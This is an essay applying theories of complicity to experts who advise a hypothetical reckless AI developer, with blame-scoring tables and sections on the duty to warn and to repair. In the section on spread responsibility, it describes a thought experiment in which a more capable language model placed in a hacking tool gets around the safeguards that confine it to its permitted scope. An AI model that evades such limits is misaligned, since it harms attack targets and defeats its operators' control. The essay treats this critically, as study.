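Lepora and Goodin's best-known example is Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the German war effort while he saved more than 1,200 Jewish workers. In the later book, they argue that Schindler still did something wrong, because good intentions do not change the fact that a person has contributed to a wrong. This view also has a practical advantage. People who admit that they are contributing to a wrong, instead of thinking their motives excuse everything, have a reason to contribute as little as possible and to collect evidence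 for a later trial.

One objection to a doctor taking part is that governments might torture less if every doctor refused. Lepora and Millum agree that a doctor should consider this if her own refusal would have a foreseeable effect. Usually she has no evidence that it would, and they think she should not neglect a patient on a guess. Another objection appeals to the doctor's integrity, as Williams did for George the chemist. Lepora and Millum reply that abandoning a patient may violate her values just as badly.

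They would still keep the flat ban in the professional codes, partly because it gives doctors a rule to cite when they refuse. But when a doctor breaks it, they would judge that case individually. They also say that no formula can determine the right choice, because the consequences and the patient's wishes matter as well as the degree of complicity.

The comparison with AI is weakest on consent, because the doctor can ask the person at risk but the expert cannot ask everyone the invented team's model might hurt. Experts also have fewer excuses. Lepora and Millum excuse a doctor who helps because she could die if she refused, but not one who hopes for promotion, and an adviser who would lose only a fee is much closer to the second doctor. The certificate is still a good model for the safety review, in which the expert gives the answer that protects people and leaves out whatever would help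 the team build.

### Taking part and making a difference

Lepora and Goodin require at least a possible effect, but the philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity*, does not. On his view, people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. A crew member might truthfully say that the same number of people would have died without him, but Kutz still holds him accountable for the firestorm.

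For Kutz, knowing about a wrong is not quite enough to make a person complicit. They must also intend their act as part of what the group is doing, though he interprets this broadly. For example, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Even if he dislikes this, he is complicit if he keeps working with the company. Miriam, a pacifist, does research with likely military uses in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. She cannot escape complicity by saying that she only works in the lab, because her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

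Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves well enough to separate their job from its purpose without strain. She would ask whether a person's description of their role is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation they work with. This is a useful test for advisers. "I only point out mistakes" poorly describes negative guidance on the invented team's trial runs, because the team would use the criticism only to make the runs work. "I only review the safety tests" may be accurate if the founders would delay a release after a bad result, but not if they only want a review to show investors.

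Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues against Kutz that nobody can be complicit without making a causal contribution. If a burglar borrows tools but never uses them, the lender has tried to help and failed, which may be wrong but is not complicity. For Gardner, the help need not be decisive, so if the burglar does use the tools, the lender is an accomplice even if the burglar could have got in without them.

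Kutz rejects a stricter view, which he calls the Individual Difference Principle, under which people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to whether it happened. The table applies all four views to an expert who deals with the invented team.

| What the expert does | Individual Difference Principle | Gardner | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the fault in the trial runs one day before someone else would have | Not accountable | Complicit | Complicit | Complicit, though less central |
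| Posts the explanation, but the team finds the fault before the letter arrives | Not accountable | A failed attempt | Accountable, if the expert meant to join in | Complicit, because the letter might have helped |
| Refuses and tells nobody | Perhaps accountable, if a warning would have stopped the run | Perhaps complicit, if well placed to prevent the harm | Not complicit, having taken no part | Not complicit, unless the silence encouraged the founders |

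The first row is a serious problem for the Individual Difference Principle. If two experts could each explain the fault, each can say that the other would have done so anyway, and neither is accountable for an answer that the team really used. The second row is harder for Kutz. An unopened letter shows a lot about the expert's judgement, but it is odd to say that the letter makes the expert answerable for people the model later injures. Gardner seems right about that letter once the facts are known. But an expert who is still deciding whether to post it cannot know whether it will arrive in time, so the most useful test at that point is Lepora and Goodin's, which depends on what the act might contribute.

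Gardner also explains why "someone else would have done it" is usually a bad excuse. An arms dealer may be right that his competitors would have made the sale, but this cannot justify his selling weapons, because he does not do it to keep them out of the market. Similarly, an expert who reviewed the invented team's tests for the fee cannot later claim credit for keeping a careless reviewer out of the job.

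### Scoring four advisers

Reagle's version of the formula can be applied to four hypothetical advisers to the example project. The critic gives negative guidance on the failing run. The reviewer checks the safety tests. The name-lender contributes only a well-known name. The silent refuser declines every request and tells nobody about the danger.

In each case, the founders commit the same wrong by training and releasing a powerful model without proper safeguards. Let the wrong's badness be 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

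| Adviser | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| Name-lender | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Reviewer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Silent refuser | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The critic's score is (1 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.3) = 0.94. The critic contributes the most because the fault may be the only thing holding the team back, and nobody can withdraw a hint once the engineers have heard it. The critic also somewhat wants the run to succeed.

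The name-lender never asked for the team's records, and so knew less than the others but should have known more. A name can attract money and staff, although the founders can remove it from their website. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on prescribing drugs to people who already use them, relies on a distinction by the philosopher Gregory Mellema that also applies to this adviser. Enabling a harm means supplying a key ingredient, facilitating it means making it more likely, and condoning it means endorsing it. The name-lender condones the project, and also facilitates it if the name impresses an investor.

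The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Critic | Name-lender | Reviewer | Silent refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team was about to find the fault anyway (critic's contribution 0.2) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0 |
| The critic does not care whether the run succeeds (shared purpose 0) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0 |
| The name wins over the main investor (name-lender's contribution 0.9) | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0 |
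| A favourable review leads to an early release (reviewer's contribution 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The founders go ahead because the refuser has promised silence (refuser's contribution 0.2) | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| The wrong is much less bad (badness 0.2) | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 |

The critic comes first in every row, and loses that place only if two things change at once, for example if the team was about to find the fault itself and the lent name won over the investor. The order of the other three is much less stable. A careless favourable review can be worse than lending a name, and a promise of silence can be worse than a careful review.

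Whether the critic is more to blame than the name-lender also depends on the critic's shared purpose, a motive that nobody else can observe. At the original value of 0.3, the name-lender is more to blame only if the critic's contribution falls below about 0.07. If shared purpose is zero, that threshold rises to 0.44.

The scores have no unit, so 0.94 does not mean that the critic is nearly three times as guilty as the name-lender. Two people who disagree about the facts could also hide their disagreement by choosing different decimals. More seriously, the formula counts only contributions to the wrong. It gives the silent refuser a perfect score and the reviewer a worse one, although the reviewer is the only one of the four who did anything to make the public safer. If the review lowered the total danger, it was probably justified overall, and its 0.08 is a reason to take care rather than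 to refuse.

### Does rare knowledge create a duty to act?

A score of zero seems too generous to the silent refuser. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case in fertility clinics, some of which sell patients expensive extra treatments that do not work. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a doctor who never uses the treatments, but knows that colleagues do and says nothing, is not complicit. Stanbury and colleagues call this acquiescence and argue that it still creates a responsibility to act. The doctor does not have to be heroic, but must respond in some meaningful way, such as by raising the problem with the clinic.

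Gardner goes further and argues that failing to prevent a wrong can itself be complicity. He limits this by asking who is best placed to step in. People can usually prevent their own wrongs more easily than other people's, and they often know too little about a stranger's plans. An expert who has read the invented team's records can no longer claim ignorance, and may be one of very few people who understand them.

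Rare knowledge matters because each expert's warning adds more when fewer people understand the danger. But an expert with many informed colleagues cannot assume that one of them will speak up, as the He Jiankui case showed.

Experts have more duties than people who never studied the subject. This may seem unfair, but it would be worse if experts could avoid their duties by not looking, and Stanbury and colleagues hold people responsible for not knowing what they could reasonably have found out. These duties have limits. Lepora and Millum expect doctors to accept moderate risks for others, but not to die for them. By that standard, an expert should accept losing a client or getting an angry letter from the founders' lawyers, but perhaps not financial ruin, especially if an official could learn the same facts another way.

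Rare knowledge gives the expert a duty to warn much more readily than a duty to assist. The skill that lets the expert recognise the danger is often the skill the team needs to finish its model, so a duty to use it for anyone who asked would oblige the expert to answer request (b). The expert has the strongest reason to help with the safety review, because a competent review protects other people and few people can do one.

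### Responsibility spread over many contributors

An adviser is rarely the only contributor. The hypothetical model would also depend on 60 engineers, an investor, a computer supplier and perhaps an attacker who misuses it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, study this problem of multiple contributors for programs that use a language model to break into computer systems with little human direction. One company trains the language model, someone else builds the tool around it, and a third person uses it against a target.

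Happe and colleagues put primary responsibility on the user, who has delegated a task and must answer for its foreseeable results. But they also consider a theory by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under which many harmless-looking acts can add up to a serious harm. In his theory, everyone whose act helped cause the harm is fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended, although good reasons can override this.

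Under Glover's principle of divisibility, 20 experts who each gave the hypothetical team a small hint would split the responsibility, whereas Floridi would start by holding each responsible for the whole result. Glover's approach suits compensation, because victims who deserve $20 million should receive it only once, so the contributors have to divide the payment. But each expert can owe a full explanation even if the other 19 have given theirs, and Floridi's approach fits that better.

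Happe and colleagues test Floridi's approach with a thought experiment. A tool-maker builds a hacking tool with the best available safeguards, which keep it from attacking systems outside its permitted scope. A user later replaces the tool's language model with a more capable one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen. The tool-maker has helped cause whatever happens next, but Happe and colleagues doubt that the tool-maker should be blamed, because that would mean judging an earlier decision by what is known now.

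The conclusion is sound, but real advisers will seldom meet its conditions. By 2026 anyone who works with AI can foresee that developers will replace a model with a stronger one, even if they cannot foresee which safeguard will fail. An expert who helps the hypothetical team make its first model refuse dangerous requests should state in writing that the work covers only that model and that the team must test the next one afresh. If the second model caused harm, the expert would then have a good defence, but a poor one if they had called the method "reliable" without qualification.

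How closely people worked together also matters. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan argue that shared intentions, mutual influence and common knowledge each widen the range of other people's acts for which a group member is to blame. They treat this range separately from how much blame the member deserves. An adviser who joins the founders' weekly planning meetings may therefore be responsible for some of their decisions about release, while one who sends a single report from outside is probably responsible only for the report.

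### What an adviser owes after harm

An adviser has some duties even if the advice changed nothing. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the crews who bombed Dresden had a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa did not. They owed regret, remembrance, confession and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. Information, corrections and practical help are much more useful than an adviser's regret to people injured by the invented team's model.

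The adviser should first tell investigators what they knew, when they knew it, and what they advised. Lepora and Millum note that doctors forced by governments to assist with torture have often been among the first to give international tribunals essential evidence. They suggest that such doctors could secretly collect evidence while they work and report confidentially to an international "ethical ombudsman". Happe and colleagues similarly recommend that makers of hacking tools build in logs so that others can reconstruct an incident. An adviser can do the equivalent by keeping a dated copy of every recommendation and reply. Gardner observes that helping to hide a wrong afterwards can arguably be a separate wrong, so an adviser who destroys this correspondence may be more to blame for that than for the original advice.

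The critic should tell investigators exactly which theories the engineers dropped after the two sides talked, because this may show how the team finished its model. The critic need not make the list public, because publishing it could help another reckless team.

How an adviser should put things right depends on who relied on them. A reviewer who missed a serious fault should amend the report publicly and warn any other client who uses the same test. An adviser who lent their name to a project should withdraw it and write to the investors and recruits who may have trusted it, since deleting the name from a website will not notify them.

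Advisers should help with repair for free, and those who contributed more should help more. They should start with the victims and the released model. If the founders ask the critic to help retrain the model so that it stops assisting attackers, they are asking for more of the know-how that made it dangerous, and retraining their copy would not fix the copies others have already taken. The critic can do more good by helping investigators trace those copies and explaining to victims how the attack worked. Someone else should lead the inquiry into the critic's own advice.

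An adviser who refused and said nothing has no advice to correct and little harm to repair, but may still have the founders' first letter. The letter proves that the founders knew their trial runs were failing and intended to start the main run whatever anyone said. The adviser should give it to the investigators without waiting to be asked.
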